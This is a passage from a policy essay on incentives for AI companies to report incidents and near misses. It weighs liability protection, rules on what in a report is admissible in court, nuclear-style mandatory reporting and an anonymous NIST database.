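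The worry is reasonable. Suppose a company expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million if it reports a near miss. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out anyway and costs it $60 million. Saying nothing therefore costs $6 million on average, which is less than reporting would. The government could change that by protecting the company from most lawsuits, so that reporting costs less than $6 million, or by raising the cost of being caught hiding an incident above $200 million.

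Protection from lawsuits is easier to introduce, and the task force's advice to agencies in November tended to favor it. But people harmed by an incident might get no compensation, and a company that expects not to pay has less reason to prevent the next one. Protecting only near misses would avoid much of this, since they harm nobody and leave little to compensate.

Another compromise is to make a report's facts admissible in court but not its analysis, much as US law does with the NTSB's reports. An AI company could then speculate about causes without creating evidence against itself, and anyone it had harmed could still prove what happened.

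Companies can report incidents under threat of liability, as nuclear operators do. The operators report because the NRC requires it and has inspectors at the plant who might notice if they didn't. The disclaimer at the start of Southern California Edison's report on San Onofre suggests that the threat still affects how they write.

Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST for AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity works well when thousands of pilots might have written a report, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. NIST could publish combined figures instead, but these would leave out the sequence of events that another developer would need to recognise the same problem in its own systems.
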